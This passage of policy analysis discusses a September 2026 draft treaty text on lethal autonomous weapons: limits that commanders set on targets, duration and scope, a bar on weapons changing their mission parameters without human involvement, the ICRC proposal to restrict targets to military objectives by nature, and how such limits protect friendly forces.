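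The draft contains no figures, and it would be hard to write any that suited both a ship's gun and a search drone. A treaty could instead require commanders to set the limits before each use and record them. The draft comes close to this, but under it states only "should" adopt such limits, while weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit are "prohibited". The experts had recommended limits on targets, duration and scope in a 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The published summaries of the September 2026 text don't make clear whether it still includes all four limits.

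The draft also says that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, for instance by learning during an attack. This restriction would keep the weapon closer to the version that testers saw. The draft adds that states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature". These include tanks, which are military objectives because of what they are, but not civilian lorries, which become military objectives only when an army uses them. This limit would make a weapon's target category easier to test, because whether an object belongs to it would not depend on how the object is being used.

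The law of war exists largely to protect civilians and people who are out of the fight. A rule about target types would do little for friendly forces, since a friendly tank is as much a military object as an enemy one, and a weapon that attacked only its own side's tanks could fully comply. Of the proposed limits, those on area, duration and number would protect friendly craft most, and a military could impose all three on itself without waiting for 2028.
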